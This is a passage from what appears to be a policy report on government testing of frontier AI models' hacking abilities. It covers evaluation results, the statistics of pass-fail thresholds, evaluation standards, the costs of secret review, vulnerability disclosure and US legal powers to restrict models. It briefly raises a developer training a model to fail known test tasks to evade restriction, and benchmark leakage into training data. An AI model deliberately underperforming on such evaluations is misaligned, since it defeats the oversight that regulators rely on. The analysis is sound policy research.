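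AISI concluded from these numbers only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, which suggests that an attacker who could spend more on tokens would do better. The post does not include the challenges, the transcripts or the exact model version, though AISI describes the network in a separate paper.

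In the joint test of Kimi K3, the two institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5.

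The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is too wide to be chance. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, since eight percentage points on ExploitBench amount to about three tasks, but it also did better on the network. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its overall score came from one benchmark. They mention using private benchmarks but do not publish the contents.

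The two institutes also give different figures for how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, a smaller lag than CAISI's eight months. These findings are compatible, because CAISI combined five subjects and the British institute looked only at hacking. An official who quoted either figure without saying which abilities it covers would mislead people.

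### Eighteen tasks out of forty

None of the three reports includes a threshold, so no score in them could be borderline. Suppose a government restricts any model that can solve at least 50% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. It tests a model on 40 such tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model solves 18. The score is 45%, so the model appears to avoid the restriction.

Forty tasks are only a sample of the tasks the government cares about, however, and a different 40 might have produced a different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how different. With an observed rate *p*, a number of tasks *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

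(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 40, the interval is centred on 45.4% and extends 14.7 points either way, from about 31% to 60%. It includes the 50% threshold, so the test does not establish whether the model can solve half of such tasks. If the model kept scoring 45%, the testers would need nearly 400 tasks, more than CAISI's 285 puzzles, before the top of the interval fell below 50%.

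The government could collect more data, but it may not have 400 good tasks or the time to run them. It then has to decide how to treat a model when the result is uncertain. It could restrict a model only when the whole interval is above 50%, which would allow this one to be released, or clear a model only when the whole interval is below 50%, which would make the developer wait. Statistics alone can't settle which rule to use, because the choice depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from delaying a safe one.

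The interval also depends on which accuracy the threshold refers to. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. If the rule concerns only these 40 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between the model's attempts.

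That variation can have a larger effect than the choice of tasks. If a model solves a task on 10% of single attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If all 40 tasks were like this, the model would solve about four under a one-attempt rule, far below the 50% threshold, and about 26 under a rule that counted the best of ten, well above it.

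The jump would be smaller if the model failed more consistently on the same tasks. A model that always solved the same four tasks and no others would also average 10%, but extra attempts would not raise its score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these two models. In more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, the Princeton researchers found that a model often got a different result on the same task under identical conditions. They want testers to publish the results for each task across repeated runs, which would let readers work out the effect of extra attempts.

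Both counting rules can be reasonable, depending on the attacker. The best-of-ten test fits an attacker who can keep trying a stolen database all night with little penalty for failing, while the single-attempt test better fits one whose first mistake will set off an alarm. A threshold of 50% therefore means little unless the government also states the tasks, the model version, the safeguards, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

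Published results based on few attempts also need to be read with caution. Shah reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The Wilson intervals for these two success rates overlap (about 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%), so chance could explain the difference. The newer version also finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

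### Which standards exist

Governments have written much guidance on these questions, but little of it is final. The International Network's guide, from July 2026, is one of the finished documents. It grew out of talks that included a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025, which produced what NIST called a "preliminary consensus". The guide covers automated tests in which a model answers questions. It does not cover red-teaming, trials with human participants or the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, although many of its practices apply to those tests. Most of the hacking evaluations above involve agents, so the guide does not fully cover the tests that matter most for a cyber threshold.

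AI 800-2 is the main American document on running benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 as a voluntary draft with three parts, on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. It advises testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid overgeneralising, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The Princeton researchers support the draft but object that it treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would make repeated attempts a basic requirement.

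Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), concerns the effects of AI systems in real use. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), also a NIST draft, proposes templates for describing models and datasets to the public. A further draft, on NIST's list of recent publications, covers studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

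NIST also writes "zero drafts", proposals that it hands to outside standards organisations to develop further. NIST (2025) outlines one on AI testing, which NIST wants to fit with current and future standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The work is at an early stage, and NIST expects its zero drafts to change during formal standardisation if a standards body takes them up.

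| Subject | Issuer | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question-and-answer tests | International Network | Finished, July 2026 |
| Statistical analysis of benchmark scores | NIST | Finished, February 2026 |
| Running and reporting benchmarks | CAISI | Draft; comments closed 31 March |
| Effects of AI systems in real use | NIST | Draft; comments closed 6 October |
| Public documentation of models and data | Amironesei and Dunietz | Draft, July 2026 |
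| Studies of how much a model helps people | NIST | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| General framework for AI testing, meant for ISO/IEC | NIST | Outline only |
| Common pass mark for dangerous hacking ability | None | Missing |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion) and external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory). The Code sets these requirements for test quality but lets the developer choose the tasks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated more on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, than on frontier models.

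Shared software has advanced further than formal standards. The British institute released Inspect as open-source code in 2024, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar package called Moonshot. Both include many public benchmarks and record what happens in each run. When CAISI uses Inspect, a British tester can reproduce the set-up without rebuilding it. Evaluators still make the policy choices, so two laboratories can run the same task in Inspect with budgets that differ fiftyfold.

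Joint exercises expose such differences. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 several institutes took part in an exercise on AI agents, which covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The British and American institutes later signed a single set of results for the Kimi K3 assessment. NIST's programme of tests on hidden data could add another common measure. PYMNTS reports that the programme is voluntary, was due to start in the summer of 2026 and will grow in four phases. It also reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results.

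Few countries could run such tests themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. It calls for coordinated testing that produces comparable evidence others can review.

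The drafts also have to keep up with the models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Comments on AI 800-2 closed in March, but NIST had still not listed a final version among its publications in early December. A standard that prescribed particular tasks could be out of date by the time it was final. Rules on what testers must disclose would go out of date more slowly, because readers need to know the budget and the number of attempts however hard the tasks become.

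## What does secrecy protect, and what does it cost?

The case for secret evaluation rests on four claims: published tests leak into training data, detailed results can help attackers, some tests reveal what an intelligence agency knows, and developers share more when they trust the government to keep their secrets. All four are partly true, but they justify hiding different things, as the table shows.

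| Claim | Criteria | Test items | Results | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests leak into training data | At most the exact threshold | Tasks still in use | Transcripts, but not scores | Nothing |
| Results can help attackers | Nothing | Tasks that contain working attacks | Details of an attack, until a fix exists | The same details |
| Tests reveal intelligence | Only criteria that name a secret target or technique | Tasks built on secret knowledge | Scores on those tasks | Any part that relies on those tasks |
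| Developers share more in confidence | Nothing | Tasks that contain a developer's data | Technical details of the model | The same details |

### Leaked tests

Test questions can reach a model's training data in several ways. A developer scraping the web may collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions that contain its questions. Some developers include the questions on purpose to score higher, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). Filters that remove exact copies miss paraphrases.

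*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, provides direct evidence of leaks. It found that some base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also found signs that AI agents remembered tests meant to be hidden, so keeping tasks private reduces the problem but does not end it.

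A government has good reason to hide any test task it plans to use again. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, and a developer that wanted to avoid a restriction could train its model to fail the tasks it knows about. The government must also hide the transcripts, which contain the tasks and often the solutions. If it publishes a sample task to show readers what the test is like, it should stop using that task.

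Disclosing a test's criteria, unlike disclosing its tasks, does not give developers the answers. A developer might learn only that the test covers attacks on web browsers, for example. The case for disclosing the exact threshold is less clear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. A developer that knew both the tasks and the threshold could adjust its model until it scored just below, but the threshold is much less useful if the tasks are secret.

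### What attackers and foreign governments could learn

A score gives an attacker little help. An attacker can't learn how to attack a network from AISI's published success rate for Mythos Preview, but might from the transcript of a successful attempt. Testers also learn which tricks get past a model's safeguards, and attackers could use those tricks until the developer fixes the weakness. Scores do show attackers which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking, though they can learn this about an open-weight model by running it themselves.

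The argument that secrecy protects intelligence work applies mainly to agencies like the NSA. Suppose the NSA spies on a foreign government through flaws in a make of router, and tests whether a model can find them. Publishing the tasks would reveal the flaws. Even publishing the score could reveal too much. If the NSA reported that the model found three of the five flaws, the manufacturer would know how many to look for.

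An overall score across hundreds of tasks would not have that effect. The agency could also put the sensitive tasks in a separate classified test and publish more about the rest. Some good hacking tests, such as ExploitBench, are public.

### What developers will share

CAISI's testing under the May 2026 agreements depends on developers sharing information, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported. An unreleased model with reduced safeguards is an obvious target for thieves, and few developers would hand one over without strict confidentiality. This is a reason to protect the developer's material, but not to hide the government's own criteria.

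Publishing scores doesn't seem to stop developers from cooperating either. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April and was testing a newer version in May. One company's cooperation is weak evidence about other developers, but it counts against the idea that they will share only if testers publish nothing.

Secrecy may even discourage developers from joining government reviews. Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes this argument about Executive Order 14409 in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Liu points out that developers can neither examine the classified tests nor check that the government treats every company alike, so the time and effort of a review may outweigh the benefits of joining (full text in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). This is a prediction,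 and the companies at the August briefing reportedly agreed to the arrangement anyway. Developers can reasonably want the government to keep their information confidential while publishing the rules it applies to them.

None of the four claims gives much reason to hide the August framework, which reportedly sets out definitions and procedures. Officials do not seem to have treated its existence as sensitive. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that they told companies they would hold a public event to promote it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The government could publish most of these without revealing any test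 tasks.

### Mistakes and missed plans

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. In the earlier example, a model solved 18 of 40 tasks and fell below a 50% threshold. If the marking program had wrongly failed three correct answers, the true score would be 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. A developer with the transcripts could find that fault, or the opposite fault that led to a needless restriction, in an afternoon, but could not find either if told only that its model had passed or failed. Developers also have little reason to look for errors in their favour, so the public needs someone else to check for those.

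The Federation of American Scientists attributes the risk to the NSA helping to set the threshold while its director decides which models cross it. The director must consult CISA and others, so the Federation's memo overstates its case in claiming that nobody with technical expertise can catch a mistake. However, all the named officials work for the executive branch, and the order doesn't require any of them to rerun a test.

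Developers also need to know how long a review might take and what could prolong it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based," according to a Politico report cited by PYMNTS.

Secret criteria can make a launch harder to plan. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The broad release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. Published criteria might not have shortened the delay, but they would have let OpenAI and its customers plan for it.

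### Favouritism and uninformed buyers

When officials choose in secret, they can favour a company, or appear to, and no one can settle whether they did. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee, or a president holding back one company's model while a competitor he has invested in releases its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the White House can't easily rebut suspicions of favouritism while the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them are secret.

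The political right has a similar worry. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argued in May that a government that can delay a release can extract concessions, first on security and then on what a model may say. He pointed to China, where regulators began with a light registration scheme and later withheld approval until models satisfied them on ideology. He objects to the power itself, so publishing the rules would not resolve his objection. But it would make new demands easier to notice, because outsiders could compare them with the published criteria.

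Some evidence comes from an older American programme, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to bring government and industry together on security. CISA never published clear criteria for membership. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most of the first members were very large companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Verizon, and CISA's own advisory committee later urged it to explain how organisations could join. CISA had good reasons to start with large providers, because they protect many customers. But without clear published criteria, a small company that was left out could not tell whether it had been rejected on merit or lacked connections.

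A buyer, such as a hospital choosing between two models, would like to know whether the government tested either one and what it found. If the hospital sees no result, it can't tell whether the developer never submitted the model, the model fell below the threshold, or officials found something serious and kept it quiet. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI testing to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and savers need to know that their bank meets strong standards. The comparison supports publishing standards and conclusions, but it doesn't require publishing everything an examiner sees, since bank examiners also keep a great deal confidential.

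### Do the large companies gain?

A company that has read the framework can plan its release around the review, prepare the documents officials want and tell customers that it follows the government's process, while a competitor that has not read it must guess what the review requires. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy therefore helps the largest developers, and the groups behind the coalition letter fear that it could entrench those developers' models.

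There is fairly good evidence that officials left many companies out. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. Stan repeats this but relies on Gold, so the two articles count as one source. Axios separately reported that companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained.

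The exclusion was only partial, since some of the companies that Forlini listed at the August briefing were small. The participants also discussed open-source models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive prominently advocates them, was there. Some of the gaps may also have an innocent explanation, which is that officials invited mainly the companies the framework would affect. Axios reported that it would probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

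That explanation would be more convincing if the framework defined its terms. Because "state of the art" has no clear meaning, a small developer cannot know that the rules will never apply to it. Large developers also face a disadvantage that others do not, since they may have to wait up to 30 days while officials test a model. The evidence for unequal access is strong, but a lasting commercial advantage is still a forecast, because no published figures show customers moving to reviewed models. Publishing the framework would remove this particular advantage with little harm to security, since the tests could stay classified.

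### Designs between secret and open

A government could publish the criteria and keep the tasks secret, much as an examination board publishes a syllabus before the exam. Developers could then prepare, and outsiders could judge whether the government was testing the right abilities. But they could not check whether the hidden tasks matched the published criteria or whether the marking was fair.

Evaluators may eventually be able to publish some tasks as well. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes releasing them in a form that testers can use but models cannot learn from in training. That would address leaks into training data, but it would not help with tasks that reveal intelligence, because people could still read or reconstruct them.

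Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the tasks, transcripts and marking. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict terms. A review by cleared outsiders can show that someone other than the deciding agency checked the work. The public still has to trust the reviewers, so it matters who pays them and whether they can publish a disagreement.

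Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. They want every report to cover its scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance. A fixed list of headings makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject unnoticed, but readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing pages support the conclusion. The stated level of assurance would help them judge how much to rely on that conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define four levels but do not think the top two are feasible yet. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

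Delayed publication lets outsiders find errors, and it suits tasks that the government has retired. But it comes too late for a developer that has already missed its launch date, and the model may have changed by then. The agency could also put its tasks and threshold in a file and, before testing, publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from that file. When the agency later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that officials did not change the threshold after seeing the score, although this would not show whether the threshold was sensible.

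A second agency could repeat the test. If it got a similar score with its own set-up, a configuration error would be a less likely explanation for the result. But both agencies could make the same mistake if they used the same tasks and marking program, so the second agency should ideally write some of its own tasks. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that CAISI, an obvious candidate, has the staff to test enough models within 30 days.

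### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

In its October 2026 memo, the federation proposes combining outside review with published criteria while leaving the final decision to the NSA director. The Defense Department would hire federally funded research and development centres to run the classified tests. These centres are non-profit institutions that work mainly for one government sponsor. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have cleared staff and secure facilities.

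The officials Trump named in the order would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep complete logs and write a classified report. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The third answer is useful for results like 18 tasks out of 40, where the data can't support a yes or a no. The report would also cover methods and limitations, and the NSA director would then decide.

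This approach is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors check a product and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its version would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, and would initially handle roughly 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, that is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. Even the low estimate is twice CAISI's annual budget.

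The centres would have no financial stake in a developer's success. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund them. The federation concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". The centres also would not write the benchmark, so their involvement would not fix one that tested the wrong skills. Their reports would be classified, so the public would learn nothing new about a model. The written record would be most useful if an inspector or a court with access to classified material later had to establish whether the director's decision matched the evidence.

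The second proposal is cheaper and would be public. NIST would take public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners, which would cost about $2.5 million up front and under $1 million a year afterwards. A partner might have to show that it has a specific security use for the model, can protect it, and will log its use. The partner's commercial advantage should match the public benefit. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify a company but could not be the reason for choosing it. A rural hospital network could check its eligibility against the criteria, though outsiders would still need the names of the chosen partners to see whether officials had followed them.

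### A flaw without a patch

Suppose that during a classified test, a model finds a previously unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals and banks use to run their websites. The model writes code that exploits the flaw, and there is no fix.

The testers should first confirm that the flaw is real and privately tell the people who maintain the software. The executive order's clearinghouse could help with both steps, but Just Security notes that companies' participation is voluntary. The White House text does not connect the clearinghouse to the classified tests, so it doesn't guarantee that a flaw found in those tests will reach the maintainers. The NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government has a separate procedure for weighing that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

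The government could immediately publish the model's name and version, the test conditions, and the fact that the model found and exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software. It could also publish any restriction it had imposed and the legal basis. It should leave out the name of the software, because an attacker with a similar model who knew the name would know where to look and that the search was likely to succeed. If the description would still identify the product, officials could report several findings together. Anthropic made a general statement of this kind about Mythos Preview.

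The testers could name the software and describe the flaw once a patch exists and users have had time to install it. Skilled attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, so a long silence after the patch protects users less than it seems to. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it, which stops the maker from postponing the fix indefinitely. After disclosing the flaw, the testers could publish most of the transcript, including how many attempts the model needed and how much computing it used. They would then have to retire the task, but the patch would already have made it less useful.

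Some material should stay secret for as long as it could do harm. This includes working attack code, which remains dangerous if, for example, old hospital equipment can't receive the security update. It also includes lists of organisations that haven't installed the update and any intelligence technique the testers used. The developer's trade secrets should also stay out of the report unless the developer agrees to publish them.

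Even after the patch, the model may be able to find other flaws. If the government restricts the model, the published reason should therefore be its general ability to find and exploit such flaws. Officials can describe that ability on the first day without naming the software.

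## Which laws let the US government restrict an AI model?

A president can ban a product by executive order only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to do so. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court found that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

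Trump issued Executive Order 14409 under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a stock phrase, and cited no statute that would let officials stop a release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) concludes that he could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without such a statute, either current or new. But agencies keep their existing powers, so officials who want to restrict a model have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

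Most of the laws that let the US government restrict an AI model concern foreign trade or government purchasing. They give the government the least power when an American developer with only American staff offers a model only to American customers.

### Export controls

The administration used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), lets the Commerce Secretary require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export includes sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. US citizens, permanent residents and some refugees are not foreign persons. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Selling a model to a US citizen within the United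 States is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

Under the part of the Act that deals with emerging technologies, agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security through a joint process that includes a period for public comment. The Commerce Department can then control those technologies, and it can start by informing a single company by letter that it needs a licence. A developer that received such a letter could ask whether officials had ever put its technology through the joint process.

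BIS has used these "is-informed" letters before. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia to restrict sales of certain AI chips to China and Russia, with immediate effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from other departments that licence applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). That makes them fast, but the Act also calls for a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system, and a private letter to one company is neither transparent nor predictable.

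Commerce also has to show that what it is controlling counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, but a closed model's weights normally stay on the developer's servers. Some outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might count as controlled technology. Remote access is the most doubtful case, since export rules have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

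Open-weight models have better protection from the export rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (2026), most unclassified software and technology falls outside them once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exceptions include some encryption software and files for making guns. A model whose licence limits redistribution might not qualify.

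The Act has one power that is not tied to exports, which covers Americans' activities, "wherever located", that relate to missiles or to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, among other things. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by a legal research institute, notes that BIS defines support for such weapons very broadly and that giving someone access to a model might sometimes qualify. The power could conceivably cover a domestic release of a model that helps people make pathogens. That would be a strained reading, because a developer that sells a general tool usually doesn't know that a particular customer is making a weapon.

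### Emergency powers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main law behind American economic sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A president might try to restrict foreign use of an AI model in the same way.

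The Supreme Court narrowed this law in February 2026. Trump had used it to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country, but in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling leaves the power to block exports in place, because the law expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" them.

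The justices also disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that the executive branch has an extraordinary power. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the tariffs and saw no exception for emergencies. One reason they ruled against Trump was that no president had used the Act for tariffs in its half-century of existence. A developer could make a similar argument about export law, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the administration used in an unprecedented way.

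But only those three justices joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute settled the case. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". A developer would therefore do better to argue first from the wording of the particular statute, since all six justices in the majority read IEEPA narrowly on that basis.

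IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", under a provision Congress added in 1988 that lawyers call the Berman Amendment. The text, quoted in OpenJurist's *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc*, covers these materials in any format and lists examples including films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A model's written answers seem to qualify. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them, and LawAI considers the question unsettled.

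Harvard Law Review is only partly right that the export rules lack this exemption. The emerging-technology section of the U.S. Code forbids Commerce to use the section's powers on any technology the IEEPA exemptions describe. Commerce cited that section in its June letter to Anthropic, so the exemption may matter there too. It would not directly affect the letter's other legal ground, a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The exemption also does not cover some material already under export control.

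Another set of rules, based on IEEPA and on Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, covers information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. Commerce used these rules in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and it could try to use them to keep a Chinese AI service out of the American market. They are a poor fit for an American model, because Trump aimed the order at technology coming into the country.

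### Laws that reach domestic companies

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct American industry for national defence, which Congress has defined broadly. Officials can allocate materials and facilities, demand information, and make companies put government orders first. In 2023, President Biden used the power to demand information to make developers report safety test results for their most powerful models.

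Stopping a release would take a much more aggressive reading of the Defense Production Act. LawAI describes a scenario in which officials order a developer that fails safety requirements to work on something else first, but considers it unlikely. No administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any use of these powers in late 2026 depends on a later extension.

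Two supply-chain statutes let agency heads exclude a supplier from certain government purchases if they find a risk that someone could use its products for sabotage or spying. The administration relied on these statutes when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A designation can also affect contractors' work for the government, but it doesn't stop a hospital or a bank from buying the supplier's models.

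Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret when a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The applicant can seek compensation but risks criminal penalties for disclosing the invention. Such an order might stop the publication of a new training method. It would not affect a developer that never applied for a patent, and AI companies can protect their methods as trade secrets instead.

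The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including in domestic sales. It has reached settlements that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. To block a frontier model, the FTC would have to persuade a court that releasing it was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. LawAI thought the agency was unlikely to use this power to create a licensing system.

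| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | Purely domestic release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | A security or foreign policy concern about an item reaching foreign people or places | Commerce Secretary, through BIS | Exports, transfers abroad and releases of technology to foreign nationals | No, except perhaps support for certain weapons |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | President, usually acting through the Treasury | Transactions with a foreign interest, except informational materials | No |
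| Information and communications technology rules | Technology linked to a foreign adversary | Commerce Secretary | Sale or use of that technology in the United States | Only with such a link |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | President and delegated agencies | Untested as a ban; mainly redirects production and collects information | Possibly, if the powers are in force |
| Supply-chain exclusion statutes | A finding of supply-chain risk | Head of an agency | Certain government purchases and related contract work | No |
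| Invention secrecy orders | A patent application that could harm national security if disclosed | Patent office, at a defence agency's request | Disclosure of the invention | Only disclosure of an invention in a patent application |

None of these laws gives officials clear power to stop a purely domestic release, but few frontier developers could benefit from that gap. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice in June, so it withdrew both models for everyone. A developer that checked every customer's nationality could avoid that problem but would lose its foreign revenue. It might also have to keep foreign employees away from the model, and Rozenshtein warns that American AI companies depend on foreign researchers.

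### Is approval before release a prior restraint?

Congress could close the gap with a new law, but a law that required approval before a model's release would face a First Amendment objection that it was a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of these restraints because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed.

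Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of restraint on speech. A "classic" restraint targets particular speech, such as an order that classifies a piece of AI research. The government can justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative restraint is a general licensing scheme, which courts are more willing to accept if it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Mark and Scher would classify a rule on releasing models as administrative and expect courts to allow it.

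The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of encryption software much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it at conferences, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

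An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, objecting that officials could hold up publication without clear standards, a firm deadline or adequate review by a judge. But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in early 2000 before a rehearing took place. The panel's reasoning is therefore not binding on any court.

Other judges reached different results. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), officials allowed the export of a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. A district court upheld the refusal because the government was concerned with what the disk could do and not with any message on it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

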